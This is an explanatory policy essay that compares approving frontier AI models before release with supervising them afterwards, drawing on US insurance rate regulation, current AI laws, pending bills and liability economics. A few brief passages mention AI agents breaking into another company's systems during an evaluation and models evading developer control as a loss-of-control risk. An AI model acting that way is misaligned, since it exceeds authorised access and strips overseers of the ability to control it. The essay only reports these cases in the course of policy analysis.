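# Approving AI Models Before Release or Supervising Them Afterwards: Evidence from Insurance Rate Regulation

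## How American states review insurance prices

Governments are deciding whether a company should need official permission before it releases an advanced AI model (pre-deployment approval) or be supervised by a regulator after release (post-hoc supervision). American states have used both approaches to regulate the prices of car, home and business insurance. Since the 1960s, some states have required insurers to get approval before charging a new price, while others have let insurers charge it first and reviewed it later, if at all.

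Car insurance differs little between states, and often the same companies sell it. An insurer that sells car policies in both Pennsylvania and Ohio needs approval from Pennsylvania's insurance department before it raises its prices there. In Ohio, it sends the department the new prices and starts charging them without waiting for approval. Economists have used such differences between states, along with changes of law within single states, to measure how requiring approval affects prices, the supply of insurance and insurers' behaviour. Traffic, weather, medical bills and liability law also vary between states, so comparing states doesn't isolate the effect of approval. The *2022/2023 Auto Insurance Database Report* (2025) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators work together, warns readers to treat direct comparisons between states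 "with a high degree of caution".

### What the law asks of a rate

An insurance rate is the price of one unit of coverage, such as one car for one year. To calculate a customer's bill, called the premium, the insurer usually starts with a base rate and multiplies it by factors for the driver, the vehicle and the place. In an example from the NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024), a base rate of $200 and a factor of 0.90 for a car that is cheap to repair give a price of $180. Regulators may review the overall level of rates, the factors, or both. They separately review the policy form, which is the wording of the contract.

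An insurer sets its price before the accidents happen, and some claims take years to settle. A rate is therefore a forecast of what claims will cost, and the reviewer has to judge that forecast. The NAIC concludes that a year with better or worse results than the insurer predicted does not prove that the rate was too high or too low.

State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is excessive if it brings in more than the company needs for an acceptable profit, and inadequate if charging it for long would endanger the company's solvency. A price difference between customers is unfairly discriminatory if differences in expected cost cannot reasonably explain it. Some states also ban particular factors, such as gender or marital status in car insurance, even if they help predict claims.

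The first two parts conflict. *Auto Insurance* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists four goals of state regulation: affordability, solvency, availability and fairness. It acknowledges that affordability and solvency conflict. In some states, the law treats no rate as excessive if the market is competitive. Michigan has a rule of this kind for car and home insurance, and *Michigan bill would strip rate-excess shield from insurers* (Santiago, 2026) reports on a bill to repeal it.

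### One filing from start to finish

When an insurer thinks its car rates are too low, its actuaries, the specialists who forecast claims, start with premiums and claims from several past years and restate both as if they belonged to the period ahead. They recompute the old premiums at today's rates and scale up recent claims to allow for payments still to come. In one NAIC example, an insurer has paid $175 for the latest year's accidents after twelve months, and the pattern of earlier years implies a final total of $525. The actuaries also adjust claims for rising costs. At 3% a year, with 35 months between the old accidents and the new ones, claims go up by 9%. Finally, they replace the catastrophe losses in those years with a long-run average.

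The result is a projected loss ratio, which is expected claims (with the cost of handling them) divided by premiums at current rates. The insurer compares it with a target loss ratio, the share of premium it can pay out in claims while still covering its expenses and profit:

target loss ratio = (1 − variable expenses − profit) ÷ (1 + fixed expenses ÷ losses)

indicated rate change = (projected loss ratio ÷ target loss ratio) − 1

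A hypothetical insurer spends 17% of premium on commissions, premium taxes and other variable expenses, seeks a 5% profit, and has fixed expenses equal to 4% of losses. Its target loss ratio is 0.78 ÷ 1.04, or 75%. If its projected loss ratio is 81%, the formula indicates a rate increase of 8%.

The insurer sends this case to the state, almost always through SERFF, an electronic system that handles more than half a million transactions a year. The New Hampshire Administrative Code, for example, requires a description of each rate change and of any departure from earlier methods, the proposed dates, a notice if the filing includes a predictive model, and an actuarial memorandum. Staff first check that the filing is complete. A reviewer then checks whether it complies with the law and writes to the insurer if anything is missing or looks wrong. For some kinds of filing, the Washington Administrative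 Code's *Rules for responding to an objection letter* require the state to give the reasons for its objections and cite the relevant statutes and cases. The insurer must then answer each objection separately.

State regulators routinely object to insurers' filings before approving them. Insurance Journal's *Regulator Objections Quantified* (2026) reports that 44% of 20,183 approved filings from the year to May 2026 had received at least one objection, according to an analysis by ZestyAI, a company that sells risk models to insurers. The share was 53.2% for home insurance and 50.7% for personal car insurance. The sample includes only approved filings, so it doesn't show how many filings insurers withdrew or regulators rejected.

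Much of the argument is about judgement more than arithmetic. If the reviewer thinks a 2% trend fits the evidence better than 3%, the 9% uplift in claims falls to about 6%, and the hypothetical insurer's 8% increase falls to about 5%. The department may then approve the request, approve a smaller change or reject it. In one uneventful case logged by the State of Maine (2026), Acuity, a mutual insurer, asked on 25 March 2026 for an average increase of 2.5% for 1,324 car policyholders and received it in full, with effect from 24 June.

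### The same filing under each system

States differ in what an insurer may do while its proposed price is under review. The table shows how each system would handle the 8% increase. The examples come from the NAIC's car insurance report and its *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), which covers many more lines of insurance.

| System | What happens to the 8% increase | Example |
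|---|---|---|
| State-made rates | The insurer cannot decide it alone. The commissioner, or an industry bureau with the commissioner's approval, sets rates for all insurers. | Title insurance in Texas |
| Prior approval, no deemer provision | The insurer charges the old rate until the department approves the new one. | Car insurance in New Jersey, where the NAIC lists no deemer |
| Prior approval with a deemer provision | The insurer waits, but the law treats the filing as approved if the department has not acted by a deadline. | West Virginia, 60 days |
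| Flex rating | The answer depends on the band. Changes inside it need only a filing; larger ones need approval. | Needs approval in South Carolina (7% band); needs only a filing in Kentucky (25% band) |
| File and use | The insurer files first, then charges the new rate at once or after a set wait. The department may object later. | Ohio, no set wait; Nebraska, 30 days |
| Use and file | The insurer charges the new rate at once and files within a set time. | Missouri, 10 days |
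| No filing | The insurer charges the new rate and keeps its supporting records for the commissioner to inspect. | Wyoming, while the market is competitive |

Regulators group file and use, use and file, and no filing under the name competitive rating. Insurers can wait longer under these systems than under prior approval. Washington State requires prior approval, but a filing takes effect after 30 days if the department does not respond, or after 45 if it extends the period. The NAIC chart lists Michigan car insurance as file and use, yet insurers there must wait 90 days unless the director shortens the period.

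When a department disapproves a rate already in use, the decision usually applies only to future premiums, according to the NAIC, so the insurer keeps what it has already collected. Some states, however, can order refunds. Florida lets car insurers either file a rate 60 days before using it or charge it first, file within 30 days and risk having to return any excess. *Efficiency Consequences of Rate Regulation in Insurance Markets* (Tennyson, 2007) describes regulators under the filing systems as largely passive. Most competitive rating laws still return a line of insurance to prior approval if the commissioner finds that its market is no longer competitive.

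### From price-fixing to approval, and partly back

In 1869 the Supreme Court held that insurance was not commerce, which left its regulation to the states. Insurers openly and legally pooled their claims records and set prices together through rating bureaus. One reason was that forecasts based on many companies' claims are steadier than those based on one company's. Insurers and governments also feared that price wars might bankrupt insurers and leave customers with worthless policies. New York's legislature authorised four bureaus in 1911, subject to state examination, and in 1922 told the insurance department to review most rates for reasonableness.

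In 1944 the Supreme Court reversed its earlier position and ruled that insurance was interstate commerce, which exposed joint pricing by insurers to federal antitrust law. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left regulation with the states and exempted insurers from antitrust law to the extent that the states regulated them. According to Tennyson, states read that condition as an instruction to regulate rates. The NAIC adopted a model law in 1946, every state had a rating law by 1948, and nearly all of them used prior approval for car insurance until the 1960s.

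This first form of approval did as much to keep prices up as to keep them down. The bureaus set the rates, few insurers filed their own, and regulators worried about underpricing at least as much as about profiteering. Regulators later focused more on excessive rates, and Tennyson points to many cases in which they granted smaller increases than insurers had requested. Regulators can therefore use the same legal power to keep prices up in one decade and down in another, a point that does not depend on Tennyson's general argument against rate regulation.

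In the early 1960s states began to drop the approval requirement, and by 1986 the GAO counted 27 that had adopted more competitive approaches. In the late 1980s the main bureaus also stopped filing final prices and began to file only expected claims costs, to which each insurer adds its own expenses and profit. But some states brought regulation back when premiums were climbing, often with compulsory price cuts. Massachusetts brought it back for car insurance after a single year of competition, and California's voters imposed prior approval through Proposition 103 in 1988.

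### Which states use which system

The NAIC table of 2025 law for personal car insurance sorts the fifty states and the District of Columbia this way:

| System | Number | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 17 | Alabama, California, Connecticut, District of Columbia, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii, Michigan, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Washington, West Virginia |
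| File and use | 18 | Arkansas, Colorado, Delaware, Indiana, Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon, South Dakota, Texas, Virginia |
| Use and file | 9 | Arizona, Idaho, Illinois, Iowa, Missouri, Oklahoma, Utah, Vermont, Wisconsin |
| Flex rating or a mixture | 6 | Alaska, Kansas, Kentucky, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Tennessee |
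| No filing | 1 | Wyoming |

Some of the classifications in the top row are uncertain. The NAIC chart of filing methods, also from 2025, lists seven of those seventeen jurisdictions as file and use for car insurance: Connecticut, the District of Columbia, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi and Nevada. For Florida, the car insurance table itself has "Prior Approval" in one column and a note in the next that the statute specifies file and use. Both documents list Maine as file and use, yet its public log has a column for the rate change "approved". Any study that sorts states into two groups by the name of their law may therefore count some states as "prior approval" that in practice let insurers use new rates without waiting for approval.

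States also regulate some lines of insurance more than others. By Tennyson's count, 21 states actively regulated car insurance rates in 2006 (through state-made rates, prior approval or flex rating), 18 did so for home insurance, and only seven for commercial policies outside workers' compensation and medical malpractice. Regulators generally protect business customers less because they expect businesses to know more about what they are buying.

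Since the NAIC compiled its table, several states have moved towards earlier review:

- **Oklahoma.** A law signed in May 2026 lets the department review rate changes in advance, according to Amacher (2026), in *New Law Requires Oklahoma Rate Filings to Undergo Review Process*.
- **Illinois.** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed two bills in August. Amacher (2026), in *Pritzker Signs Bills Giving Insurance Department Power to Overturn Rate Changes*, describes a power to object to excessive rates, whereas Hancock (2026), in *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*, describes a power to "review and approve" them. Those are two different systems.
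- **New York.** The state had let car insurers make changes of up to 5% under flex rating. Simpson (2026), in *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases*, reported in December that every increase will now need approval.

Louisiana, by contrast, loosened its review in 2024 by replacing prior approval with file and use. In July 2026, a national council of state insurance legislators, NCOIL (2026), re-adopted a model bill that would put personal insurance under use and file and end rate filing for commercial lines.

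### How economists measure the effects

Average premiums are a poor guide to the effects of regulation, because a state with many crashes will have expensive insurance under any system. Researchers therefore often relate premiums to claims. The loss ratio is claims paid or owed divided by premiums. Its inverse is the unit price, which is what customers pay for each dollar of claims. An insurer that collects $100 million and owes $80 million in claims has a loss ratio of 80% and a unit price of $1.25. The extra 25 cents goes toward expenses and profit, as does the income the insurer earns by investing premiums until claims fall due. GAO figures for the whole property and casualty industry in 1983 give a loss ratio of about 82%, or a unit price of $1.23.

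A low unit price can mean that regulators have held down profits or that insurers have low operating costs. It can also result from a hailstorm that struck after insurers had set their prices, so a single year's figure is weak evidence of either.

Regulation can lower prices in two ways. Rate suppression holds average prices below the competitive level. Rate compression narrows the price gap between high-risk and low-risk customers. For example, a market might have equal numbers of careful drivers, who each cost $600 a year in claims, and risky drivers, who each cost $1,400, with competition producing a unit price of $1.25.

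| | Careful driver pays | Risky driver pays | Average premium | Overall loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | $750 | $1,750 | $1,250 | 80% |
| Suppression | $660 | $1,540 | $1,100 | 91% |
| Compression | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,250 | 80% |

Rate suppression changes the statewide loss ratio, but rate compression does not, because careful drivers' higher premiums offset risky drivers' savings. A researcher who looked only at that ratio would conclude that a regulator who compressed rates had done nothing.

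Insurers respond to both suppression and compression by turning people away. Suppression may make any customer unprofitable to insure, while compression affects risky drivers first. People whom no company will insure voluntarily end up in the residual market, a pool or state plan that must cover them. Its rates are usually subsidised, and other policyholders or insurers make up the losses. Every state has a residual market for car insurance. In home insurance, the residual share of the market grew from 2.4% in 2019 to 3.9% in 2024, according to the Insurance Research Council's *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market* (2025). The council, which insurers fund, attributes part of the growth to slow approvals. The cost of claims also rose steeply over those years, which would have pushed customers out of the ordinary market wherever prices lagged behind.

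## What AI laws and proposals require before and after release

As of December 2026, no American law makes a company wait for official approval before it releases an AI model. China comes closest to such a rule. The European Union, California and New York instead require companies to notify officials or publish safety documents, much as a "file and use" rule lets an insurer charge a new price once it has filed the paperwork. Since the summer, however, senators, campaigners and Anthropic, a leading AI company, have proposed letting the US government stop a release.

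The insurance scale fits AI models imperfectly. A new insurance price takes effect on a single date, but a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability at the time) goes through training, use by the company's own staff, early access for selected partners and then public release. A rule can apply at any of these stages, so two laws that both require "notice" may require it months apart for the same model.

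### Rules already enacted

The table lists the systems from strictest to loosest. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the others are in force.

| Rule | Nearest insurance system | Who reviews | Trigger | Timing | If the reviewer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Prior approval in practice | Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Registration before launch in practice | The provider waits |
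| EU AI Act | File and use | European Commission | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | Notice within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing that threshold | The release goes ahead |
| California's SB 53 | Filing only | Nobody beforehand; the attorney general enforces | A new or substantially changed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Public report by the day of release | The release goes ahead |
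| New York's RAISE Act | Filing only | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | Incident reports within 72 hours | The release goes ahead |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None; participation is voluntary | Federal agencies, led on designation by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Advanced cyber capability, above a classified threshold | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The release goes ahead |

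China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services could influence opinion. The filing rules that the measures rely on resemble use and file. A provider has ten working days after launch to file, and the authority then has thirty working days to register a complete filing. In practice, the companies behind public chatbots register their models before launch, after officials have tested the answers. Classifying China by the wording of its filing rules would therefore put it in the wrong group, and the same is true of several American insurance states. Much of the assessment concerns what a model will say, including about politics. The measures do not cover a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

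The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The developer must also test the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke unwanted behavior, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not approve models before release, but it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

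California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives officials less to decide. Large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model's uses and restrictions, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Insurance reviewers judge rates against a standard set in law, such as whether a rate is "excessive", but under SB 53 each company largely writes its own standard, and the attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue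 threshold for large developers.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act keeps a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state department that will house the new AI office also regulates insurance and has just ended flex rating for car insurance.

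### The federal government's voluntary review

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

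The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, and the public release may come later still. The order does not let the government refuse permission when the 30 days end. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". No American insurance department has a system like this; even in Wyoming, the commissioner can demand to see car insurers' records.

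The length of the review was disputed from the start. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

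Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The government had still not published it some weeks later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell what officials do when a test goes badly. In insurance, by contrast, anyone can look up the rate increase that Acuity requested in Maine and the one it got.

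OpenAI announced within days that it would let the US government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department for security testing. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia went further and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for internal controls and independent audits, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework.

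### Proposals that would let someone stop a model

Four American plans would create binding federal duties but let companies release a model without prior approval. Three of them would let the government or a court block the release.

Senate majority leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) outlines based on Reuters reporting from September. In October, Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill, which *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes from a Politico report. Anthropic's chief executive set out a broader plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The fourth proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Trahan's office has published a section-by-section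 summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

| Proposal | Who could act | Trigger | Time limits | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The federal government; the company could challenge it in court | A model judged unsafe, among the most capable | No text published | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment | Release or use continues |
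| Amodei's plan | The government | An unacceptable risk to the public, from a release or from training and use inside the company | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next | No block, though the wait still applies |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers assess the company's safety framework; attorneys general can seek fines | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Public report before or at deployment | The release goes ahead |

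The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would both let the government stop a model, but they differ over who has to go to court. Under the Senate draft, the government could block a release, and the company would have to sue to lift the block. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first, and the company could presumably keep selling the model until the judge decided. Insurance rules differ in the same way. During a dispute, the old price stays in effect under prior approval, while the new price usually applies under use and file, so each side has a different reason to settle quickly.

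Anthropic's trigger is also narrow. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and it would have to be imminent. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion already appear in SB 53, where they help define the risks that a large developer must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may intervene. A model that could plausibly help someone build a weapon in a year's time might meet California's definition, but the harm might not count as "imminent" under Anthropic's.

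The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they assess could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Tech Times UK points out that the 72 hours would start when an assessment ended, no matter how much earlier the danger had first appeared. The draft would also prevent other federal departments from suspending a model under the same framework.

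Amodei's November plan is considerably stricter. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes its main terms. Companies would assess risks every time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. Outside evaluators would work within the companies with "roughly employee-like access". The government could block internal training as well as commercial releases, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

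The reason for regulating a company's internal use of a model is that the model can do damage before anyone outside can use it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. A model can also speed up the development of its successor. The proposed 60 to 90 day wait addresses this second risk by delaying the use of a new model in AI research, regardless of when the model is released to the public. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who cites Reuters for the figures, Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait, during which the new model may still do safety and security work.

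This waiting period is more like the fixed waits in some file and use states, such as Nebraska, than like approval. Such a wait gives a regulator time to review, but it protects nobody if the regulator has no staff to do so. A longer wait also burdens a careful company as much as a careless one.

### Bans and tests as a condition of release

Other proposals would put the burden on the developer from the start. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, published a draft bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The bill would require independent safety testing before a company used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and it would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the testing requirement applies before any use, it would cover models that a company kept for its own staff.

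Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Superintelligence Act, unveiled in September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). State insurance law has no equivalent ban, since even the strictest insurance department reviews a price to settle on one the insurer may charge.

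In 2023, before either bill, a US Senate framework published by Sen. Blumenthal's office called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they tested models before deployment and reported incidents. A 2025 bill would have set up a mandatory testing programme in the Energy Department and prohibited deploying models outside it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the bill's minimum penalty as $1 million per day. The FRONTIER Act also has a daily penalty, but with a maximum of $1 million for each violation.

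Congress may also decide whether states can keep their own rules. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's October draft would replace some state requirements on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. A House discussion draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would have barred states for three years from having laws aimed at the development of AI models. In November Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. Economists have used differences between states to study insurance, and they could not do the same for AI under a single national rule.

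None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now work with Democrats on safety.

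### Enforcement after the fact

Regulators have meanwhile used general laws that predate frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It is relying on its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it needs neither an AI statute nor a computing-power threshold to act. The subpoenas compel the companies to provide evidence but don't take their models off the market.

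California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The complaint came about four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. The suit may still change how companies behave well before then, because a developer that expects to pay for foreseeable harm has a reason to prevent it.

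Some campaigners want to make such suits easier to win. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. According to the bill's findings, developers now routinely use contracts to shift liability to the businesses that build on their models, although those businesses have limited means of testing a model or preventing harm. The institute has thus proposed both checks before release and stronger liability afterwards. Insurance regulation can also combine the two, since a state can approve an insurer's prices and still let customers sue over an unpaid claim.

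### The case for licensing and the case for private governance

Supporters of licensing point to industries where a mistake can kill many people. In the United States, a manufacturer must get a new airliner's design certified before airlines can carry passengers in it. A drug company needs permission to begin human trials and then approval to sell the drug, and a nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) cites air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing as precedents when it discusses licences for frontier AI. On this view, a company should have to show that its product is safe before release, because compensation comes too late for the victims of a disaster.

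Drugs and nuclear power also show that licensing can begin before a product is sold. Drug regulators step in before the first human trial, and nuclear regulators before the reactor runs, which is closer to Amodei's plan for internal training than to a single check at release. The analogy is weaker on evidence, because a drug regulator can ask whether patients in a controlled trial did better than those who took a placebo, whereas no AI test is yet accepted as comparable proof that a general-purpose model is safe.

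Opponents of licensing worry about delay and about who would write the rules. The executive order contains a promise not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposed a more detailed alternative that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under this plan, the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be optional, but developers that joined and met the standards would be protected from certain lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The hope is that specialist bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature or agency could, and that the legal protection would give companies a reason to accept them.

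Ball also wrote a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which relies on disclosure and on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It would set a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state regulation.

The FRONTIER Act uses part of the private approach. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses independent organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, whereas other bills might fix technical standards in law. King argues that this lets the rules change along with the models. The government would still need some technical skill to recognise when a licensed organisation is doing this work badly.

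The two camps disagree more about liability than about whether inspectors should be public or private. Ball would have private bodies offer companies legal protection in return for joining. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that following AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, agrees on both points. If they are right, a voluntary scheme needs another way to attract the companies that most need checking. Stanton reports that Amodei would make the rules compulsory, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

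## Economic theory: when checking first beats checking later

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four conditions that determine whether safety rules or lawsuits work better.

| Condition | Favours rules before the fact | Favours liability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The regulator knows more than the company | The company knows more than the regulator |
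| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the company's assets | The company could pay in full |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims are scattered or can't trace the cause | Victims know who harmed them and would sue |
| Administrative cost | Lawsuits would cost more than inspections | Accidents are rare, so courts would see few cases while a regulator would have to check everyone |

Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth buying, since it prevents $2.5 million of harm on average. A company with $500 million in assets that expects a lawsuit after any accident will buy it. A company with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $500,000 on average, and it won't buy it. The richer company won't buy it either if victims would sue only a third of the time,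 because its expected saving drops to about $830,000.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the general version. Society wants each company to choose the spending on care, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × h

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm it would do. A company that faces only lawsuits will instead minimise

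x + p(x) × (chance of being sued) × (h or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Unless a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, accidents look too cheap to it and it takes too little care.

Regulation goes wrong for a different reason. The regulator in this model doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets a single standard that suits the average company. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. This matters less if the companies are similar. If they differ a lot and expect to pay for the harm they do, liability works better.

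Often the best policy combines a safety standard with the threat of lawsuits. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits, because the fear of being sued leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. But the standard is unnecessary if companies would pay for all the harm they caused, and lawsuits add nothing if companies would pay for very little of it.

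Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also recommend a combination, but they start from the uncertainty of negligence law. A company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and it may not know beforehand how much care the court will require. Some companies will guess too low, and a minimum standard makes them take more care. This standard, too, can be lower than one used without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* extends the case for using both to deaths and serious injuries, which no payment can fully compensate.

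Shavell's conditions support advance review of insurance rates more strongly when a rate is too low than when it is too high. An insurer that overcharges can usually afford refunds, and although few customers would sue over $80 a year, a regulator can order refunds for all of them at once. But an insurer that undercharges may be bankrupt by the time the claims arrive. Tennyson found that American regulators nevertheless came to focus more on rates that were too high.

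### Approval, withdrawal and liability in one model

Shavell compared safety standards with lawsuits, which leaves out much of what insurance departments do. A company can follow a standard without asking anyone's permission, and a department can reject a rate already in use without anyone suing. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) combines approval, later withdrawal and liability in one model.

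In their model, a new product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before launch, the company can pay for tests, and everyone sees the results. After launch, ordinary use continues to provide evidence at no cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. Everyone revises their estimate of the chance that the product is good as evidence comes in.

A planner who cared only about society's interests would use three cut-offs for the chance that a product is good. The planner might abandon the product if the chance fell to 20%, launch it if the chance rose to 80%, and withdraw it if the chance fell to 40% after launch (these numbers are invented). In this example, a product with a 30% chance of being good is worth testing but not selling, because tests don't expose the public to it. A product needs better evidence to enter the market than to stay there because the planner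 can still test more before launch.

In the model, a company earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so left to itself it would launch at once and never withdraw. Under liability, the company pays for the time that a bad product stays on sale. Under withdrawal regulation, the regulator orders the product off the market after enough bad news. Under authorisation, the regulator controls both the launch and the withdrawal. None of these tools directly controls how long the company will keep paying for tests before it gives up.

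The main result depends on that decision and on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If those outside benefits are small, a company under authorisation keeps testing unpromising products for too long, because it would gain most of the value of a success and bear none of the harm from a failure. Liability discourages this. If there are no outside benefits, making the company pay for the full harm produces the ideal outcome without requiring approval.

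If the outside benefits are large, as with a vaccine, the company pays for all the testing but receives only part of the benefit, so it gives up too early. The threat of damages would make it give up even earlier. Above a certain level of outside benefit, Henry and colleagues would therefore drop liability altogether and set the standards for approval and withdrawal below the ideal level, to encourage companies to keep testing. Below that level of benefit, they would keep the ideal standards and add some liability.

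In the model, the case for authorisation over liability grows with the good a product might do for others. This may seem odd, but part of the explanation is that companies in the model can always pay the damages they owe, so the bankruptcy problem doesn't arise. In Shavell's work, that problem favours advance rules for very dangerous products.

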